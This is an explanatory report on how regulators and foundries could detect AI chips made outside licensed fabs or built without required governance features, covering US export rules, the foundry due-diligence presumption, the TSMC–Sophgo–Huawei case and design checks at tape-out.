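# Detecting AI chips made outside licensed fabs or designed without required safety features

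## How an AI chip is made and where the rules can be evaded

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic in AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Training a leading model can take thousands of them. Governments that want a say in who builds such models have therefore tried to control the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the reasons: large training runs need physical infrastructure and a lot of power, a state can restrict who gets the chips, and the number of operations in a run is a rough measure of what the model can do. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed further rules on which plants may make AI chips and which functions every such chip must contain.

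Rules like these can be evaded in two ways. A company or a state can make chips in a plant that the regulator does not license or know of, or it can order chips to a design that leaves out the required functions. Detecting either is different from detecting smuggling, in which someone takes a lawful chip to the wrong place. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives an example of smuggling: the buyer of 2,400 AI chips set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In a case like that, investigators can start from a legitimate sale. They have no such record for a chip that the regulator never knew about, so most of the evidence has to come from its manufacture.

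### From design to finished chip

Different companies usually design and make an AI chip. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers. They hire a foundry, a company that runs fabs to make other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is a convenient one to follow. TSMC makes it on a variant of its 5 nm node. (A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and the number is a label, not a measured size.)

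Logic design comes first. Engineers describe what the circuit should do in something close to a programming language, simulate it, and use specialist software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to turn the description into a network of logic gates. They also license ready-made blocks from other firms, such as the circuits that connect the chip to memory. This work leaves source files, licence agreements and software logs, most of which the designer holds. The foundry holds a few records too, because the engineers need its confidential design rules and component models for the manufacturing process they plan to use. A foundry therefore tends to know about a customer well before the order arrives.

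The engineers then decide where every gate and wire will go. They record this in a layout file, often in a format called GDSII, which gives the shapes to be made on every layer of the chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many to check by eye, so software compares the file with the foundry's rules and the intended circuit, and stores the results. The layout file is the earliest object from which a regulator can see what the silicon will contain.

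Tape-out is the release of the finished design for manufacture. The designer sends the foundry the layout file and an order listing the customer, the process and the expected volume, so a second company now has the design.

The foundry or an outside mask shop then makes the photomasks, which are plates used to print the chip's pattern on wafers, one layer per plate. Software first distorts the shapes to compensate for the optics, so the plates do not exactly match the layout file. An advanced chip needs dozens of plates, and a set costs millions of dollars. Foundries keep the plates for repeat orders, which makes them a durable physical record.

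Wafer processing takes roughly three months. Machines coat a 300 mm silicon wafer, print a pattern on it, etch it, deposit new material, polish it, and repeat the cycle, for many hundreds of steps in total. The fab's control software logs each batch at each machine, and the work uses electricity, gases and chemicals in amounts that depend partly on output. An H100 die (one piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer) measures 814 mm², so only about sixty fit on a wafer, and the yield (the share of dies that work) reduces the number of usable dies.

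At wafer test, the foundry or a contractor touches each die with fine needles and records which ones work. Around this stage, many manufacturers burn an electronic chip ID (ECID) into each die, which typically encodes the batch, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer.

Packaging brings in more companies. TSMC packages many AI chips itself, and others go to an outside packaging and testing company (an OSAT), such as ASE or Amkor. The packager cuts the wafer and mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without HBM, a modern AI chip would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Their sales records and the packager's records give a count of AI chips that does not depend on what the fab reports.

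In the final test, a tester runs the packaged chip at full speed, sorts units by performance, and blows tiny fuses to switch off faulty or unwanted parts. The chipmaker can also load secret keys at this stage. The test logs link each die's ECID to the serial number on its package. The chip then goes to a board or server maker.

### Which chips the rules cover

A covered chip is one powerful enough for the rules under discussion to apply to it. The US export rules measure power mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

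TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The formula adds up all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

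Nvidia's data sheet lists the fastest version of the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This figure excludes a shortcut for tables with many zeros, which the US rules also leave out. Data sheets count a multiply and an add as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of 989, or 494.5, and TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, about 15,800. The main US control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also applies from 1,600 upwards if the chip has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre, and the H100 has about 19.

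TPP depends on which units are switched on and how fast they run, and the chipmaker sets part of that with fuses and firmware after the silicon is made. An inspector looking only at the die could therefore badly overestimate the TPP of a chip such as Nvidia's H20. Nvidia built the H20 for China from the same generation of design, and its TPP is about 2,370, just below a lower tier of the US rules that starts at 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

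### What a governance feature is

A governance feature is a function built into a chip to enforce or prove compliance with a rule. Four kinds recur in the proposals, and they are at very different stages of readiness.

Location verification is the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km per second, times 0.01 seconds, halved for the round trip). A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also add delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server in Singapore, for example, or that it is not in China if the servers are suitably placed, but it can't give an exact address. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne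 that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Attestation lets a chip prove which firmware it is running. The maker fuses a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a report on its firmware. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation and blocks unsigned firmware. But Nvidia built these functions for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari quotes a RAND report warning that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

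Offline licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a licence. In the CNAS working paper's version, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows down or stops until it gets a new one. RAND described a variant in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. An earlier report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that would block operation without valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. It estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites a further 4 years before enough of the world's chips would have such features.

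Off-switches take the idea furthest. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the die, and each one disables a piece of essential logic when its authorisation expires. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once the blocks have to resist electrical snooping and glitching, and considers the whole idea to be at the research stage.

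The evidence that a safety feature is missing depends on whether the feature is implemented in circuitry, keys or firmware. Petrie's blocks would be missing from the layout file, the masks and the die, and a competent examiner could in principle notice. A missing key leaves the silicon unchanged, so detecting it requires querying the individual chip or reading its test record. A location check in firmware may leave no mark on the hardware, and an update could add or remove it long after the chip has left the factory. The features closest to deployment are mostly in firmware and keys, so reading the layout or photographing the die would not reveal their absence. Even when a circuit is present, an examiner would still need to show that it works.

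### What is law and what is proposal

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to license fabs to make AI chips or to require governance features in those chips. "Licensed fabs", which a regulator has authorised to make covered chips, and "declared fabs", which their owners have reported to a regulator or inspectorate, exist largely in proposals. Ansari collects several schemes that would need such categories, including production controls modelled on those for medicines, a global registry of chips, and a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States currently has narrower rules, which control exports of covered chips and of the machines that make them, and require foundries to screen certain orders.

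The US Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a law requiring safety features in AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to include the act in the annual defence bill. As of early December, both chambers still had to pass that bill, which looks likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

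The most detailed guide to what the Act would require is the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026, though the final text may differ. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, every covered chip that goes abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone has illegally diverted it. On-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company, or timed pings from a server would all count, so a chip could comply without any special circuit. The text does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it exempts companies that only fabricate chips.

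That last exemption matters a lot for detecting illicit manufacture, because a foundry would have no duty under the mechanism requirement to ask whether a customer's design complies. The bill would still let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips and demand information for it from anyone involved in making them, including foundries. But the bill is aimed at diversion, and chips from a plant the US government doesn't know about would not enter the record.

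Timing is another limit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical post by a writer who claims no legal background, reports that the committee version extended the original bill's deadline for the basic requirement from 180 days to one year after enactment. The requirement could therefore take effect as late as December 2027.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia did not confirm it. In the same week as Scott's decision, the company said it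 would require cloud-computing customers outside the United States to use its software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. This requirement doesn't create a legal duty for chipmakers, but it weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible.

### Four routes around the rules

If a regulator licensed fabs and required safety features, an evader would have four broad ways around the rules, each misleading the regulator about something different.

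A customer can send a non-compliant design to a legitimate foundry, which makes the chip as designed. The customer is real and the order openly describes an AI chip, but the design lacks a required feature or contains a version that does nothing. This route exists only where a feature is mandatory. The evidence is mainly in the design and in the behaviour of the finished chip.

A buyer can evade the rules by giving false information in the order, even if nothing is wrong with the chip's design. The buyer may hide who will receive the chips, or describe a covered chip as slower than it is or meant for another use. The design itself can give the foundry evidence of a false description, since an AI accelerator has to contain large arrays of arithmetic units and fast memory connections.

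Unreported output occurs when a declared fab makes more covered chips than it reports, perhaps from a design the regulator has already approved. It requires the cooperation of the fab or of people inside it. Each chip can then look compliant, so the violation shows up only in the totals.

An undeclared fab avoids both the checks on chip orders and the inspections. It still has to buy machines and materials, draw power and employ specialists. Its chips also need memory and packaging, and they can be detected at those stages unless the builder hides memory production and packaging too.

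| Step | Non-compliant design | False customer or specification | Unreported output | Undeclared fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Feature missing from source files | Source files show the real purpose | Little, if the design is an approved one | Records of design software and licensed blocks |
| Layout file | Missing or inactive circuit | Layout at odds with the stated chip | Little | File stays out of the regulator's sight |
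| Tape-out | Compliance claim that the file contradicts | Customer details and stated use | Little for repeat production | No order at a declared foundry |
| Photomasks | Same omission on the plates | Plates show the real chip | Extra or heavily used mask sets | Mask orders, or purchases of mask-making tools |
| Wafer processing | Little | Volume out of line with the stated product | Wafers, materials and machine time above the reported total | Buildings, machines, supplies and power |
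| Wafer test | Test programme omits the feature | Test programme shows the real functions | More tested dies than the fab reported | Test equipment, unknown ECIDs |
| Packaging with HBM | Little | Memory that the stated chip would not need | More packages than reported dies can explain | Purchases of HBM and packaging services |
| Final test | Chip fails to respond as required | Real speed, real destination | Chips absent from the declared record | Chips with no traceable maker |

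Evaders could combine these routes. A front company might order a chip that lacks a required safety feature, or an undeclared fab might send its dies to an ordinary packager. Combining routes tends to leave more evidence, because each deception needs its own cover story, but it can also spread that evidence across companies and countries that do not share records.

### Who could attempt which route

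Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by what they could do to a governance feature in a chip they already own. Manufacturing is a different setting, so applying the tiers to it takes some guesswork.

Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. When attacking a chip, they would mostly look for flaws in its software and logic. During manufacture, they would most naturally use a legitimate foundry and either leave out an unwelcome feature or understate what the chip can do. A commercial fab could also under-report its output, but it would have to trust many staff and suppliers to keep quiet. Regulators can reach these firms' assets, and a moderate chance of getting caught would probably deter many of them.

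Tier 2 covers well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions, who could carry out selective physical attacks on chips. Their obvious route is to order chips through a false customer, though they would still need somebody else's design or engineers able to design an AI chip. They very likely could not build an undeclared fab for advanced chips, because one costs billions of dollars and relies on machines from a handful of suppliers.

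Tier 3 is nation-states. They could in principle use all four routes, and only they could plausibly build an undeclared advanced fab. A state may also own a declared fab or control what its managers tell inspectors, which makes unreported output far easier than it would be for a private firm. Ansari points out that even a state with specialised laboratories would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of finished chips one at a time. The more serious danger, in Ansari's view, is a compromise during design, fabrication or packaging that affects a whole production run. Leaving out a feature before tape-out also affects every chip. A well-protected feature may therefore lead a capable evader to evade the rules during manufacture instead of tampering with finished chips.

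For now, there are few places to look. By a count that Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world made chips below 14 nm in 2023, with TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominant. China is spending heavily to expand its own production, and the assessments in Ansari's survey range from "generations behind" in key equipment to domestic chips close to recent Western designs. Much of China's capacity is in plants that outsiders know about, which are undeclared only because no agreement exists under which China would declare them. A future inspectorate would have to work out what chips these plants had already made before it could tell whether any were missing.

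## Screening orders at the foundry

When a foundry receives an order for an advanced chip, it knows the process node, the die area and the name on the contract. It often can't tell how fast the finished product will run or who will use it. Under US export law, the foundry is still responsible for working out whether the order is for a covered chip, and it can be liable for getting this wrong even if the customer misled it. This screening is the main check now in use against customers who lie about themselves or their chips, but it doesn't detect missing governance features.

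For years, a foundry's main evidence was the customer's description of the chip. In October 2023, BIS added warning signs called red flags. Red Flag 19 covered any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate it, whatever the customer said about performance, and had to ask BIS for advice or a licence if doubts remained. BIS also put 13 Chinese organisations that develop AI chips on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a US licence to receive goods covered by US export rules.

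Just over a year later, BIS decided that this was not enough. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also exceed the performance limits, and the red flag did not help foundries identify them. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the limits. Some contracts barred the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. BIS therefore chose facts that manufacturers could establish without relying on the customer. These were the node, which the foundry always knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packager can work out together.

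### The presumption

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Under the rule, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export certain logic chips, or transfer them within a country, must presume that they are covered chips made for data centres. It must then overcome that presumption or treat the chips as covered, which can mean applying for a licence.

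The legal text uses the term "front-end fabricator" instead of "foundry." The term means the company that forms the circuits on the wafer, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

The presumption applies to logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon, and most of the industry adopted them at around that node. The presumption does not apply to computers and other items that the US control list classifies separately, so it matters mostly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or a packager.

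This covers a huge number of chips unrelated to AI. The 16 and 14 nm nodes are about a decade old, and phones, televisions and cars contain chips made on them or on their successors. BIS expected most of these chips to escape the licence requirement by one of three routes. One depends on who designed the chip, and the other two both depend on who packages it and how many transistors the package contains.

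### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer is a company that the US government has vetted. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's statement of a chip's TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre). Approval doesn't exempt the designer from limits on where it can send covered chips. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block.

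Companies apply to BIS for approval, and a committee of US agencies decides. The committee considers the applicant's export record, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, the export controls of its home country, and whether an on-site review is necessary. A company can't be approved if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS reasons that such companies could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

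Authorised designers get similar treatment without full vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries (A:1 and A:5), and they can't have a location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS.

BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer that wanted to stay authorised after 13 April 2026 had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day would keep its authorised status until 29 June 2027. BIS expected the extension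 to produce about 20 more approved designers.

### The transistor-count test

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the January 2025 rule lets the company that packages the chip attest to the chip's transistor count. That company can be the foundry, if it does the packaging outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved OSAT. BIS's first list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including ASE and Amkor. It also included TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which run packaging plants as well as fabs.

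Nobody has to count individual transistors. The calculation for each die is:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density here means the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre at that node. For TSMC's 7 nm process, a common outside estimate is about 91 million. At that density, a 300 mm² die has an approximated transistor count of 27.3 billion, and a 600 mm² die has 54.6 billion. The rule's basic threshold is 30 billion transistors across the whole package.

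| Contents of the package, at 7 nm | Approximated total | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One 300 mm² die | 27.3 billion | Yes |
| One 600 mm² die | 54.6 billion | No |
| Two 300 mm² dies | 54.6 billion | No |

The last row of the table shows why the packaged total matters. Chipmakers now routinely join several dies in one package to work as a single processor. A foundry that measured only the die it was making would pass the 300 mm² design, even if the customer planned to put two in one package. A foundry that ships unpackaged wafers can't know what will be in the final package, so the attestation has to come from whoever packages the chips.

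At the older 16 nm node, the density is roughly 29 million transistors per square millimetre, and standard lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 858 mm² in one exposure. The largest such die would have an approximated transistor count of 25 billion, which is below the threshold, but a package with two large dies could reach it.

The formula usually overstates the number of transistors, because real chips contain memory blocks, wiring and other areas that don't reach the maximum density. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm data-centre chip from 2020, has 54.2 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die. The formula gives about 75 billion, or 39% too many. This error puts some harmless chips over the threshold. But the foundry can calculate the estimate without relying on the customer's honesty, because it can measure the die and knows its own process.

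Transistor density rises with each new node, so the permitted area shrinks. The threshold of 30 billion transistors corresponds to about 330 mm² at 7 nm, but only 165 mm² on a process twice as dense. BIS partly offset this by raising the threshold for packages without HBM to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though the rule's explanatory text gives no separate figure for 2028. The threshold stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, which makes sense because HBM is expensive and most consumer chips don't use it.

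A transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. Large processors for laptops or network switches can exceed 30 billion transistors without being useful for training AI models. A small, efficient AI chip could in principle fall below the threshold and still exceed the performance limits. BIS thought this "very unlikely" when an approved OSAT had confirmed the count. That's reasonable for the largest AI chips, but the test is less reliable for chips close to the legal limits.

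### Checking the customer

The customer check is separate from the technical test, and it matters most for authorised designers, since the US government hasn't yet vetted them. The foundry must complete a "know your customer" form for each of these designers. The questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it or any other party to the sale matches a name on US government watch lists, and whether the transaction has suspicious features. The rule's examples include a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer raises a concern the foundry can't resolve, the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

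The foundry sends this form to BIS every quarter with the designer's contact details and a list of the covered or presumed-covered chips it sold to that designer, including product names and quantities. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, and they work with far more designers and packagers.

These reports could give investigators a baseline. If a small design company orders ten times as many chips as in the previous quarter, BIS should be able to see the jump. But foundries don't have to include sales to approved designers, so the reports leave out most of the largest AI chip companies and can't show total production. They also describe the foundry's direct customer, and a foundry rarely has records of the final user.

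Ownership is the hardest part of the check. Company registers can show where a designer has its headquarters and sometimes who its parent is, but they may not show who is paying for an order. BIS addressed this in the explanatory text of its next major rule, in November 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS said there that an existing licence requirement for chips supplied "for an entity" based in China also covers direct or indirect purchases on such a company's behalf. BIS claims that the requirement always had this meaning and advises companies that read it more narrowly to disclose any violations. A foundry therefore can't safely rely on the purchase order's address alone.

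### The TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei case

The best-known failure of foundry screening came to light three months before the January 2025 rule. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC later began making a 7 nm chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. Few details of the order are public, and they don't include what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's purpose.

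In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor for data centres, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that TSMC had matched the die to Sophgo's order and stopped shipping to the company. Sophgo denied ever having had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. In November, according to Reuters, the department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or below.

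Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated almost 3 million. Neither figure comes from published TSMC records. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so 2 to 3 million would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors, before any losses in packaging.

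Alongside the foundry rule in January 2025, BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 in China and 2 in Singapore. Sophgo was one of them. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions involved. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced a fine or a settlement.

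A basic customer check might well have missed this order, because Sophgo was a real company with its own products and no public evidence shows that Huawei owned it. Red Flag 19 might have caught the order from late 2023, depending on the chip's actual transistor count and whether TSMC knew the package would include HBM.

The January 2025 rule would very likely have caught Sophgo's order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer, so the need for a licence would have depended on the packaged transistor count. The main die of Huawei's first Ascend 910, from 2019, measured 456 mm². At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, that comes to about 41 billion. If Sophgo's die was at least that large, a packager could not honestly have attested to a total below 30 billion, and TSMC would have needed a licence to ship the chips.

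TSMC could have done this calculation at tape-out, months before the first finished wafers. Comparing the layout with known Huawei chips could also have worked at that stage. Instead, the evidence came from a finished Huawei product, when TSMC had probably already made most of the dies.

But the transistor test would have caught Sophgo partly because Sophgo was openly Chinese. The test matters less if the designer appears to come from Taiwan or an allied country, because an authorised designer can overcome the presumption whatever the size of its chip. Screening then depends mainly on the foundry's customer check and the quarterly reports. The requirement to apply for approval should help once it takes full effect, because the US government itself will then examine each company.

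### The November 2026 changes

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. Most of it concerns data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also changes the presumption for foundries and OSATs. According to its summary, designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. BIS wants more oversight of companies from those places when they use advanced fabs in third countries.

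The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports, citing the rule's explanatory text, that unless designers are approved or authorised, they can no longer overcome the presumption if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise other US security concerns. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) agrees that the remaining options depend on where the designer and its parent are based.

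| Designer | From January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Foundry can rely on the designer's statement | Still available |
| Authorised | Presumption overcome if the foundry reports to BIS | Still available, until the status expires |
| Neither, with location or parent in D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Foundry or approved OSAT could attest to a low transistor count | Attestation no longer enough |
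| Neither, from elsewhere | Foundry or approved OSAT could attest to a low transistor count | Appears to remain available |

Chinese designers can't become approved or authorised, so the presumption is practically impossible for them to overcome. A small phone processor without HBM now needs a licence, even if TSMC packages it and knows it has far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The November rule also settled a legal problem. The January 2025 presumption depended on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty afterwards about which parts still applied. The November rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Holland & Knight, creates a worldwide licence requirement specifically for foundries and OSATs that transfer covered chips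 from designers who are neither approved nor authorised. A foundry can therefore need a licence even to send a chip to a country that raises no concern.

### Paused shipments

Foundries seem to have reacted within days. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report, citing several people briefed on the matter, that both companies had told Chinese customers they would pause some deliveries while they applied for US licences. The report named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers, but did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to either. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and the pauses reportedly extended to consumer electronics.

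The scale of the halt is unclear. The South Korean news report *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) says that not all shipments stopped and that nobody had confirmed the volume. It also cites a Reuters report that TSMC told staff or partners to halt the affected part of Chinese customers' orders at 16 nm and below until licences arrived. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays Nikkei Asia's slightly different account, in which TSMC held several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. TSMC had not confirmed any of this by 22 November. As of early December, neither Samsung nor TSMC appears to have announced when normal deliveries will resume.

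If these accounts are right, the timing of the check matters a great deal. A customer whose order is refused at tape-out loses a design cycle, but if the rules change while wafers are in production, the foundry has to store chips that it has already made and may not be able to ship.

### Whether the rule is too strict

Companies object most to the rule's breadth. An industry source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars, and that delays would hit chip developers worldwide, including many start-ups in Asia. The January 2025 rule already covered 16 and 14 nm chips, although Tom's Hardware presents their inclusion as new. The November change affected how many designers could avoid the presumption for their chips.

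The burden also falls on companies outside China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't become authorised because of where they are based, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the OSAT attestation as a fast track for orders from chip designers in third countries, and reports worries that narrowing it will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies.

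The government's published estimates of the compliance burden are very low. In January 2025, BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. These estimates cover the paperwork, but not the time engineers and lawyers spend finding the answers or the cost of missing a product launch because a licence is late. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably approve licences for phone chips, but that the process could still cause serious manufacturing delays. The November rule must have increased the number of applications, since it removed a route that didn't require one.

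The argument for strict screening is that a single missed order can supply a great many AI chips. If outside estimates of the Sophgo order are right, one customer obtained enough dies for a million or more AI processors. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, made a case for a strict approach in June 2026. BIS had already described "persistent efforts" to get around the rules through intermediaries and shell companies. A delay of several weeks for some phone chips could be acceptable to reduce the risk of missing such an order, especially if the chips go to designers whose ownership is hard to verify.

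This argument is more convincing for some chips than for others. A large die from a little-known designer deserves close review, because the foundry could be wrong about both the customer and the use. A single small die with no HBM that TSMC makes and packages itself carries much less risk, and the government would learn little from a licence application that TSMC couldn't attest to. BIS could exempt such chips and still require licences for packages assembled by an outside company, where it saw the greatest risk that a foundry would miss something. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

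## Checking a design before it is manufactured

Checking whether a chip contains a required governance feature requires examining its design, because order screening can't show this. The examination would ideally happen at tape-out, before anyone has paid for photomasks. No regulator does this for AI chips today. Chip designers run most of the necessary checks on their own work, since mistakes in the masks are expensive to fix. An examiner would run similar checks but could trust the files much less, because the company that supplied them might be hiding something.

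A required safety feature can be absent, inactive or faulty. It is absent if the layout has no circuit for it. It is inactive if the circuit is there but the chip runs without it, perhaps because the circuit isn't connected to the arithmetic units or because a setting turns it off. It is faulty if it is connected and switched on but gives wrong results, such as accepting an expired licence. Absence is the easiest to notice, because an inactive or faulty circuit can look normal in the layout.

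The designer is also the hardest single party to check. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, ranks the threat of hidden malicious circuits from 0 to 10. The threat is 10 if everyone involved in making the chip colludes, 8 if everyone except the manufacturer does, and 6 if everyone except the designer does. The scale only ranks the threats, so the size of the gaps means little. Designers know the chip's internals best, so they are best placed to hide a problem where ordinary tests won't find it. This reasoning applies to missing safety features as well as to hidden circuits.

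If the rules required offline licensing, a hypothetical 5 nm accelerator with 128 compute clusters would have to stop every cluster when the chip's licence ran out. The designer would submit the source code for the logic, the netlist (a list of all the gates and the connections between them), the layout file, the firmware and a list of licensed blocks. The designer would also explain where the licence circuit is and which signals it controls.

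### A reference design

The examiner first needs a reference to compare the licence circuit with. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post on making secure chips verifiable, treats finding a trustworthy "blueprint" as a separate problem. A written rule that the chip must stop without a licence can be interpreted in many ways. A regulator could instead publish a reference design with the circuit's source code, its connections to the rest of the chip, and a list of things it must always or never do.

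No agreed reference design seems to exist for AI chips. The University of Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expects to release its first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026 and hopes to support proof-of-concept systems later. Designers could also start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security designs. Ansari says that Petrie and colleagues recommended them for a related purpose.

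If the submitted circuit matches the reference, the feature is present, assuming the reference is sound. A flaw in the reference would end up in every chip that copied it. The comparison also covers only the licence circuit, so an exact copy that controls nothing would pass.

### Checking the logic

The examiner can next simulate the design to see how it behaves. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated the module of Nvidia's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator that receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. They sent it 31 requests with no proof of authority, and it accepted all of them. Thirty reached other units, and the other went to an unused address. The module therefore has no access check of its own, but Hasan and colleagues do not call the whole accelerator insecure, because another part of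 a finished chip might block such requests before they reach the module.

A licence circuit may work perfectly when an examiner tests it alone, while the chip's compute clusters keep running regardless of its output.

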